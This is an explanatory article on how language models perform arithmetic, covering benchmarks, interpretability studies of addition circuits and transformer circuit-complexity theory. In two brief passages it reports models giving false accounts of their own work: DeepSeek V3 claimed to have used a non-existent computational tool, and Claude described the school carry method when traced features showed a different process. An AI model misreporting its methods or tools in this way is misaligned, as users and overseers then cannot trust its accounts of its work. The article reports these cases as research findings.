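| Gemini 3 | High hidden reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Ni doesn't report whether the models had tools. The two Gemini rows are the most informative because they compare the same model at different settings. With high reasoning, accuracy hardly fell on longer numbers, but each question used about 21 times as many tokens as at the minimal setting. On shorter numbers, the extra reasoning made the results slightly worse. At the minimal setting, Gemini used no hidden reasoning, but its replies averaged 169 tokens, against 38 at the high setting, so it probably put some working in the reply itself.

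Many of the wrong answers were partly right. On the longer numbers, GPT-5.4 got 65.2% of the digits right but only 40.2% of the full answers. All the models were better at recognising, comparing and converting numbers than at calculating with them. The gap averaged about 19 percentage points on shorter inputs and 27 on longer ones.

No model was best at everything. Claude could compare much longer decimals than the others, GPT-5.4 was strong at comparing whole numbers, and Gemini did best at counting digits. Ni attributes these differences to how each developer splits numbers into tokens. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the models were also trained differently.

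Models have become much better at multiplication. In an informal check called *LLM Mental Math* (2025), S. Anand asked models to calculate seven products, five times each. The easiest was 12 × 12 and the hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, the best models got six of the seven right, and none got the hardest one right. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

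The models were free to write out steps, and many did. Anand doesn't report whether they had tools. A model's own account isn't reliable evidence of tool use, since DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had checked a result with a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist.

The written steps from 2025 show how a sensible method can fail. To multiply 1,234,567 by 8,901,234, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly rewrote the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766, which makes the problem easier. It then rewrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. The rest of the calculation was right, but this error of 1,000 made the final answer too small by 1,000 × 1,234,567, or 1,234,567,000.

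The perfect scores may overstate how well the models multiply. Repeating seven products five times tests consistency more than breadth, and the hardest product has such a neat pattern of digits that it may well appear in the training data. The 2025 result for that product is also unreliable, because the checking program used ordinary JavaScript numbers, which can't hold all 18 digits of the answer, and so compared the models' answers with a rounded value. Anand corrected this in 2026 but didn't rerun the older models, so some of their 2025 answers may have been right but marked wrong.

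Newer models also make errors with a simple structure on a related task, counting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count the items in a list and reply with only the number. On lists too long for it to count reliably, Gemini 3.7 Flash was wrong 47 times when replying in ordinary digits. In 32 of those replies, its answer was exactly 100 too low, so, as in the addition errors, the smaller digits were right and a larger one was wrong. The last digit was nearly always right. GPT-5.4 never made an error of exactly 50 or 100.

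### Everyday calculations

People are more likely to ask a chatbot everyday questions about savings, medicine, building materials or their weight than to ask it to add two 80-digit numbers. In October 2025, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, in *The ORCA Benchmark*, typed each of 500 everyday questions into the ordinary chat interfaces of five systems. The systems could show their working but didn't have to, and the paper doesn't report which had access to tools.

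Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 62.8%, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 (52%), ChatGPT-5 (49.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (45.2%). Models of the same generation scored much higher on school word problems. The researchers argue that language models can plan a calculation but can't yet carry it out reliably, and they recommend handing the arithmetic to separate software.

Four of the seven authors work for Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the company's own calculator exactly, including the rounding. For someone who weighs 180 lb and is 5 ft 3 in tall, Omni's calculator gives a body mass index of 31.9, so Gemini's answer of 31.8 counted as wrong. Rounding and precision account for 34.7% of the errors. Counting them all as correct would raise the average score from about 54% to about 70%.

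Some answers also depend on assumptions that the question doesn't state. One question asks for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kg. Omni divides the weight by the age in weeks and multiplies by 52, which gives 26 kg, or 57.32 lb. DeepSeek assumed that a puppy of that age has a quarter of its adult weight and answered 26.32 lb. This was marked wrong, although the question calls for an estimate and using a different rule of thumb isn't an arithmetic error.

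In another question, someone has $40,000 and saves $500 a month for 32 years at 7%, compounded annually. Omni's answer of $1,009,919.76 is correct if the savings arrive as $6,000 at the end of each year. Monthly payments that earn interest during the year would produce more. Grok answered $1,056,211.38, and the authors blame an error in the growth of the original $40,000, but that error accounts for only about $48 of the more than $46,000 between the two answers. The rest must come from how Grok handled the monthly payments.

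Many of the failures are real, though. ChatGPT-5 gave the chance of matching five of six lottery balls drawn from 76 as 1 in 401,397, when it is 1 in 520,521. It had miscalculated the number of possible draws by a factor of about ten. Its answer for $50,000 at 5% interest, compounded weekly for 18 months, was $16.38 too high. Calculation errors like these make up 33.4% of the total, and exact computation would prevent them. Another 30% are wrong formulas, wrong assumptions and misread inputs, which a calculator would not catch.

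Ni's results on NumericBench, a test that places numbers within ordinary text, give an idea of how newer models do, though tool use and most reasoning settings are again unreported. On arithmetic in context, GPT-5.4 scored 84.8%, Gemini 3 about 77% and Claude Opus 4.6 73.2%. On a set of questions about lists of numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude 33.9%. Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on the Number Cookbook, which uses bare numbers, so skill with them doesn't predict skill with numbers in text very well.

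### Word problems and the smaller kiwis

The best-known evidence that models don't really understand word problems comes from Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates, then changed the names and numbers to make 50 new versions of each. A model that has learned how to solve a problem should do just as well when Sophie becomes Liam and 31 becomes 27, but one that saw the original question in training may do worse on the new versions.

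They also made the questions harder by adding clauses that require further steps. In a separate set, they added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. All the models saw eight worked examples and wrote out their steps. The prompt offered no tools.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
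| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In the most famous example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys stationery for $291 at today's prices, which were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90.

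The arithmetic in those wrong answers is correct, so a calculator would not have fixed the answer about Oliver's kiwis. Of the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote while solving the questions with new names and numbers, 98.3% were correct.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. They doubted that tuning would help. When they showed models eight solved versions of the same question before the one with the irrelevant clause, most of the stronger models did not improve. They also trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause. It improved slightly on similar questions but got worse on questions with two added clauses.

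Later work has weakened both of their main findings. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. With the original prompt, which allowed written steps, changing the names and numbers had a statistically significant effect on only eight models. The new questions also contain larger numbers than the old ones, a difference the Apple group had said was not significant. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models.

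Microsoft's Phi-2, one of those models, did worse on the new questions when it wrote its solutions in words. The difference disappeared when it wrote Python code for an interpreter to run. Its trouble was apparently with arithmetic, which exact computation can fix.

The other 12 models showed no significant effect, but they may still have had trouble, because a drop of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance with only 100 original questions. In the Apple results, 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original questions than on the typical new set. But all the models answered the same 100 questions, so those 21 results aren't independent evidence. A small effect is likely, at least in the smaller models, and GPT-4o shows almost none.

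The irrelevant clauses caused much bigger drops, which chance can't explain. Apple never released these questions, as *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out, so later researchers have had to write their own. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable questions in the style of Apple's examples, and GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them with written steps. At first, accuracy fell much as it had in 2024.

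GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117. It rejected, for example, a clause stating that some of a basketball player's baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change the score. On the 117 approved questions, the drop was between 0 and 2 percentage points for every model, too small to distinguish from zero. The post argues that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra information was there for a purpose.

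That is a serious objection to the original test, but it doesn't excuse every failure. Most people would count a small kiwi as a kiwi, and Liam's question is about what he should pay now. The filter may also have removed the clauses most likely to mislead a language model, since a language model did the filtering. A second model often classified the same clauses differently and kept about three times as many, though the drop also disappeared on the clauses it kept.

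A test from August supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 questions that Apple started from. The scores below give more weight to questions with more added text. None of the prompts included tools.

| Model | Form of reply | Unchanged questions | With irrelevant sentences |
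|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Final answer only | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Final answer only | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Written steps | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Written steps | 72.3% | 72.9% |

Only GPT-4o-mini did much worse with the added sentences, even though it wrote out its steps. In contrast, o4-mini, which reasons before it replies, did only slightly worse. The added sentences were probably less distracting than Apple's, because they didn't have to look relevant to the solution.

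Newer models also cope well with new names and numbers. In Ni's test, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the main set and 94.3% when the questions had an extra step, though Ni doesn't report its reasoning setting or any tools it used. Some of the test's other results are harder to believe. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the main set but 85.5% on the harder one, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26.4% on questions that GPT-4o had almost mastered in 2024. According to the LessWrong post, the models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, get nearly all questions of this kind right. The low scores probably reflect how the models received the questions or formatted their answers more than their ability to solve them.

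Failure to recognize questions that have no sensible answer has been harder to fix. Golsefid also rewrote the questions to rest on an impossible premise, so that the right response was to point this out. The three larger models did so only 7% to 8% of the time, and o4-mini was no better than GPT-4o-mini. The models usually did the arithmetic and returned a number.

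## What does a model do inside when it adds?

Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether a model that adds well has learned a rule, so they have also looked at the activity inside networks during addition. They have mostly studied direct answers to sums of two- or three-digit numbers, because many models write such an answer as a single token and so do the whole calculation in one pass through the layers.

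In each layer of a transformer, attention copies information from one token to another, and then a block of neurons (simple units that each output one number) transforms the information at each token. When a model reads "36+59=", attention brings information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign, and the neurons there compute the answer.

The main experimental method is patching. Researchers run the model on two different sums, copy the activity of one part of the network from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that part helps produce the answer. Researchers also use a weaker method, probing, in which they train a small program to read a quantity from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

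### Rough size and last digit

The best-known account comes from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the neurons, made up of 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how they followed the influence of one feature on another. For 36 + 59, they found two paths working side by side:

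1. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. This works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.
3. Both paths raise the score of 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

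The model doesn't carry from the ones to the tens. The rough path determines the tens digit, and its estimate can be off by up to 4 without making the answer wrong. If it gave 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, ten below the correct answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. But the features they had traced were the same as before, so the explanation was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learns to do them. This fits Zhang's view that describing a method and executing it are different skills, but it doesn't show that Claude's actual method is bad.

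The features also work outside bare sums, which memorised answers to written sums wouldn't explain. The one for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the next number was 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to produce the year. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal was founded, volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

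This account is based on a few traced examples, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But the features don't seem unique to Claude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of features, for the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum, in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

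### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe mathematically how a network can hold a rough size and an exact last digit at once. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Each model represents a number as a long list of values, called a vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark found they could approximate the vector for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first gives a position on a line, and each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, which repeats every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and this approximation combines a line with four circles.

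Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the two most useful circles give:

| Period of circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The circle of 100 would be enough to find the last two digits if it were perfectly precise. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of 10° would turn 95 into about 92. On the circle of 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so the same error is too small to change the last digit. Together, "about 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The circles of 2 and 5 provide a further check, since the sum must be odd and a multiple of 5. The straight-line part separates 95 from 195.

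Adding along a line alone would be far less reliable than GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer to less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced its actual vector for a number with the nine-quantity version. At the best layer, this had about 86% of the actual vector's effect on the answer. They also found that 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the test prompts correctly, and that replacing those neurons with formulas based on the circles kept about 75% of the performance.

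They suspect the network combines the two angles using an identity such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they couldn't find the step that does this. The evidence for rotation was also weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

GPT-J seems to get the last digit of a sum right more reliably than the sum's size. When it gave a wrong number, the number was exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the ones digits required a carry, so missed carries probably don't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the later layers, which turn the helix into an answer.

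*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found more of the missing mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February, rather than going round a circle of 12 months as the researchers had expected. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. These neurons worked in groups that matched circles with different periods.

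When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result of a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the expected sum in more than 60% of cases. That figure includes answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the copied result produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

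### A bag of partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), provides much of the support for the claim that models have no algorithm. The team studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using numbers short enough to fit in one token. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules, rather than memorising all the answers or following a single procedure.

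The main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but together these neurons give the correct number the highest score.

Suppose, for example, that four rules favour results from 150 to 180, results from 140 to 165, even results, and results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 satisfies all four. If the first rule failed, 148, which is wrong by exactly ten, would have as much support as 158.

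Nikankin and colleagues used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced the activity of everything else with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance on problems it normally gets right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the layers to work well. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule.

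The researchers also switched neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence that the models rely mainly on the partial rules, at least for short problems.

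It's less clear that they are something other than an algorithm. In the example above, "even" and "remainder 3 when divided by 5" together mean that the answer ends in 8, while the two ranges give its rough size. This is Anthropic's pair of paths broken into smaller pieces. We'd also expect a circle with a period of 2 to produce a neuron that responds to even results. The helix and the bag of rules may therefore partly describe the same neurons, with the helix emphasising the overall pattern and the rules emphasising the parts.

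Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. They had expected that the model might lack enough rules for these problems, but the result suggests that the rules exist and are too weak or unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, though their experiments don't rule out the simpler remedy of training that strengthens the existing rules. They also caution that models with a separate token for every digit might work differently.

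### A circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found more order among the neurons. They looked for groups of neurons that respond to one column of a three-digit sum, then tested the groups by patching. For example, they ran a model on 347 + 231, which equals 578, and replaced the activity of its ones-digit neurons with their activity during 261 + 512, which equals 773. If those neurons control only the last digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573.

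It often did. The table shows how often a swap changed the chosen digit and left the others alone, in sums without carries.

| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

All three models represent each three-digit number as a single token, so tokenization doesn't explain why they treat its digits separately. But the groups are far from a complete explanation. Most swaps in the largest model failed to produce the expected number. The groups were also large, and in Llama 3 8B about 60% of the neurons in the layers studied belonged to one of them.

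Baeumel and colleagues then tried swaps that should cause a carry. They took the ones-digit activity from 347 + 415 = 762 and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the ones digit should become 2, and a model that also passed the carry along would answer 582. The swap mostly favoured 572. The ones-digit neurons supply the digit, and some other part of the network must work out the carry.

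They also looked at the neurons most sensitive to each digit and found partial rules like those in the bag of heuristics. One neuron for even results was in the ones group, and another for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that many of the rules are fragments of digit circuits. The check was small and informal, but it fits the idea that the set of heuristics has some structure.

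Gemma 2 9B, which gives each digit its own token, works differently. Just before it outputs the hundreds digit, many neurons respond to the hundreds column and some to the tens, but none of those tested respond to the ones. The tens column is usually enough to determine whether to carry into the hundreds, but not in 478 + 326, where the tens digits sum to 9 and the carry depends on the ones.

### A carry that is nearly 1

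In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carries in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They could read both the sum of the current column and an estimate of the carry from the columns to its right in the network's activity. The estimate varied smoothly instead of jumping between whole numbers.

Their formula for the dial adds up the columns to the right, dividing the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part of the result. For the hundreds digit of the two sums used earlier:

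- In 478 + 326, the tens make 9 and the ones make 14, so the dial should read 0.9 + 0.14 = 1.04, and the carry is 1.
- In 478 + 321, the tens and ones both make 9, so it should read 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, and the carry is 0.

A small error in the reading is enough to confuse these two cases. Wen and colleagues treat this error as random noise with standard deviation σ. This predicts that the model's mistakes will cluster near whole numbers, and they did. Such noise would also explain the close carry errors in Google's tests of long sums.

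The correct information was often still present inside the network even when the model wrote the wrong digit. Wen and colleagues checked the column sum and the carry estimate against each other during the calculation, which corrected many of the errors.

### Swapped numbers and unfamiliar symbols

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested whether models follow a rule for addition by examining their answers, not their internal workings. They asked 12 leading models to add two numbers of up to 20 digits each and write out their steps. They argued that a model that has learned addition should give the same answer when the two numbers are swapped, still be able to add when other symbols replace the digits, and never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

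The symbol test replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ten letters. The prompt included a complete table of one-letter sums, instructions for carrying and two worked examples. In one version, 1996 + 126 = 2122 became dcce + dae = adaa.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
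| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned a rule. But unfamiliar symbols make addition harder for people too, and the study has no human comparison. Someone who adds fluently in digits would have to look up nearly every pair of letters, and would probably make mistakes over 20 columns despite understanding addition. The tokenizer may also awkwardly combine several letters into one token.

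The internal studies suggest another explanation. A model has well-developed circles for numbers but none for letters whose values it has just learned, so it can't add them in its usual way. The month questions support this, because Llama used its ordinary addition neurons for August, which many texts link with the number 8. The test therefore shows a real limitation, that models can't easily apply their skill to new symbols, but it doesn't show that they lack a method for digits.

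The results on order are also open to interpretation. The paper reports that some models got one order right and the other wrong in up to 20% of pairs, but an unreliable model will do that by chance. If a model gets 43% of sums right and its errors are independent, it will get exactly one of the two orders right about half the time. A stricter count includes only pairs where the order made the same difference in all ten attempts. With some randomness in the output, Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such pairs out of 50,000, too many to dismiss as chance, but Qwen2.5 72B had only 25.

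Yan and colleagues describe accuracy dipping at four to six digits and recovering at eight to ten, but the detailed figures for Qwen2.5 7B look more like a plateau. Its accuracy fell from 99% at three digits to 79% at nine, stayed there up to 13, and fell to 52% at 19. Even a sound method should produce some unevenness in models that group digits in threes.

Training on the task had narrow effects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary sums raised its accuracy on them from 83% to 97%, but its score on letters fell from 0.6% to zero. Fine-tuning on letters raised that score to 31% but left the model unable to answer in digits. General training in reasoning carried over better. A related 7B model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.9% on letters without being fine-tuned on them.

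### A patchwork or an approximate algorithm?

One interpretation of these findings is that models add using a patchwork of methods that training has fitted to common sums, and that must fail outside their range. Another is that models have a real but approximate method, which more training could make more accurate.

Some recent evidence supports the patchwork reading. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on arithmetic. A probe could find the last digit of each number being added but hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum. The model had learned an orderly representation of numbers but not a rule that extended beyond its training range. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so a method that works up to 99 may not work at 100.

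But "no algorithm" is too strong for the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same few neurons to add numbers, months and hours, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same features for sums and publication dates. Combining a rough size with an exact last digit is a legitimate way to add two short numbers, and it always gives the right answer if the rough size is accurate enough. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that shortcuts and exact computation can also coexist.

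Training appears to affect how good the method becomes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds repeating patterns in the number representations of many language models, but only certain combinations of data, architecture, tokens and training method produce patterns that separate numbers cleanly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that the training data of large models never required them to develop a systematic carry, whereas a small network trained on multiplication in a suitable format did.

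The evidence suggests that models compute short sums with an approximate algorithm that tuning can improve. There is less evidence about the newest systems, because the 2026 studies that trace addition inside a model cover only direct answers from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Long sums are harder because the dial can come much closer to a whole number without reaching it. For 444,444 + 555,555, the dial for the first digit should read 0.99999, and adding 1 to either number moves it to exactly 1. If Wen and colleagues' formula holds for two random long numbers, noise of size σ produces a wrong carry in a fraction of about 0.8σ of the columns. To get nine in ten hundred-digit sums right, a model would need a σ of about 0.0013.

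## Can a transformer do exact arithmetic in principle?

The method that Wen and colleagues' model learned requires a very precise continuous value to get carries right on long sums. Addition can also be done without that precision, by using yes-or-no decisions to determine every carry, and a transformer with the right weights can do this exactly.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when it answers directly, it must produce the first digit in the same number of steps whether the question has two digits or two thousand, although each step can use the whole question. Theorists therefore compare it to circuits that also have a fixed number of layers.

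A circuit is a set of simple gates wired together. Each gate receives yes-or-no signals and outputs one. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, an OR gate outputs yes if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so adding more of them makes the circuit bigger but no slower. The time a circuit takes depends on its depth, which is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output.

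In a survey of the field, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare transformers with two classes of circuit:

- AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and do not get deeper as the input gets longer. A gate can have any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow, but only as fast as some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square.
- TC⁰ circuits can also use majority gates, which output yes if more than half of their inputs are yes.

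Majority gates make circuits much more powerful because they can count. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't take a majority vote among an unlimited number of inputs. AC⁰ circuits can add two numbers, but multiplying two numbers of any length requires TC⁰ circuits. Some long calculations in which each step depends on the previous result are probably beyond both.

Theorists connect transformers with circuits by replacing each part of a layer with a small circuit and joining these circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is also fixed.

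### How to settle every carry at once

School addition seems to need a deep circuit, because each column waits for a carry from the column to its right. But the waiting is unnecessary. We can add up each column separately and classify it by its total:

- A column that totals 10 or more makes a carry, whatever happens to its right.
- A column that totals exactly 9 passes on a carry if it receives one.
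- A column that totals 8 or less stops any carry.

To find out whether a column receives a carry, look to its right for the nearest column that doesn't total 9. If that column totals 10 or more, there is a carry. If it totals 8 or less, or if there is no such column, there isn't. Here is the method for 56,347 + 23,255:

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
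| First number | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Second number | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Column total | 7 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Effect on carries | stops | passes on | stops | passes on | makes |
| Carry received | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of the answer | 7 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The answer is 79,602. The tens and thousands columns both total 9, but only the tens column receives a carry. The carry into the hundreds column comes from the ones column, two places away, and can be computed without first finding the tens digit of the answer.

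A circuit can check every possible source of a carry at the same time. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right produces one and each column in between totals 9. A five-digit sum needs 15 of these checks and a hundred-digit sum needs 5,050, but the circuit's depth is the same for both.

Engineers call this method carry lookahead and build it into hardware because it is fast. AMD's *Carry Logic* (2025), a page of a chip manual, describes dedicated lookahead blocks that can each add two 8-bit numbers.

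*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build the method into a transformer. Attention first copies the digits of both numbers to the position where the model is about to write. Neurons then add up the columns and work out the carries, and a final block selects the next digit of the answer. The network writes the most significant digit first, with no intermediate working, so writing numbers from left to right makes addition more awkward but not impossible. Unlike the proofs that Raju and Netrapalli cited, this one doesn't rely on unlimited precision or written steps.

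Grouping digits into tokens doesn't change the result, as long as the groups start from the right. With three-digit tokens, 44,505 + 9,416 is a two-column sum in which each "digit" runs from 0 to 999. The columns are 44 + 9 and 505 + 416, and the answer is 53,921. Grouping can still make the method harder to learn, especially if the groups start from the left and don't line up.

### Addition as a six-layer program

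Another way to show that a transformer can do a task is to write a program for the task in a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, called RASP. One pair of instructions chooses positions in the text and averages the values there, as attention does. Others work on each position separately, as a layer's neurons do. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer can't repeat a layer as often as a problem requires. A finished program shows how many layers are enough for the task.

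Rush and Weiss, in a blog post also called *Thinking Like Transformers*, use a version of RASP to add 683 and 345. The column totals are 9, 12 and 8. The program marks the hundreds column as definitely receiving a carry, because the tens total 12, and the thousands column as "maybe", because the hundreds total 9. It then replaces every "maybe" at once with the nearest definite answer to its right, which gives 1,028. The program takes six layers, or five with some care.

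Their version lets attention add values, whereas a real transformer averages them, so the true number of layers could be up to twice as high. Even 12 layers is far fewer than the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The program also lets each position look both left and right, while today's language models only look back at earlier tokens. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) adapts RASP to models that only look back. Feng and colleagues' proof already applies to such models, since both numbers come before the answer.

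### Multiplication and rounding

Multiplication is harder because the school method ends with many numbers to add up, which can require counting. Suppose five people vote, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If we add 7 to the sum of their votes, the total reaches 10 exactly when at least three people voted yes, so the tens digit shows whether a majority voted yes. A circuit that could add arbitrarily many numbers could therefore compute any majority vote, which is impossible in AC⁰.

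A single multiplication can do the same counting. With 1 for yes, 0 for no and an extra zero between neighbouring votes, the votes yes, no, yes become 10001. Multiplying this by 10101 gives 101,020,101, whose middle digit, 2, is the number of yes votes.

Feng and colleagues use this kind of argument to show how large a transformer must be when it has a fixed number of layers and answers directly. The result depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits the network uses for each value it computes:

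| Task | Size needed at low precision | Size that is enough at standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | At most the square of their length | The same at every length |
| Add many numbers | Grows faster than any fixed power | The same at every length |
| Multiply two numbers | Grows faster than any fixed power | At most the square of their length |

Low precision here means a fixed number of bits, as in the 4-bit and 8-bit formats that make models cheaper to run. Standard precision means that the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is very slow. Counting to 100,000 takes only 17 bits. Feng and colleagues treat ordinary 32-bit numbers as standard precision, since models read at most a few hundred thousand tokens.

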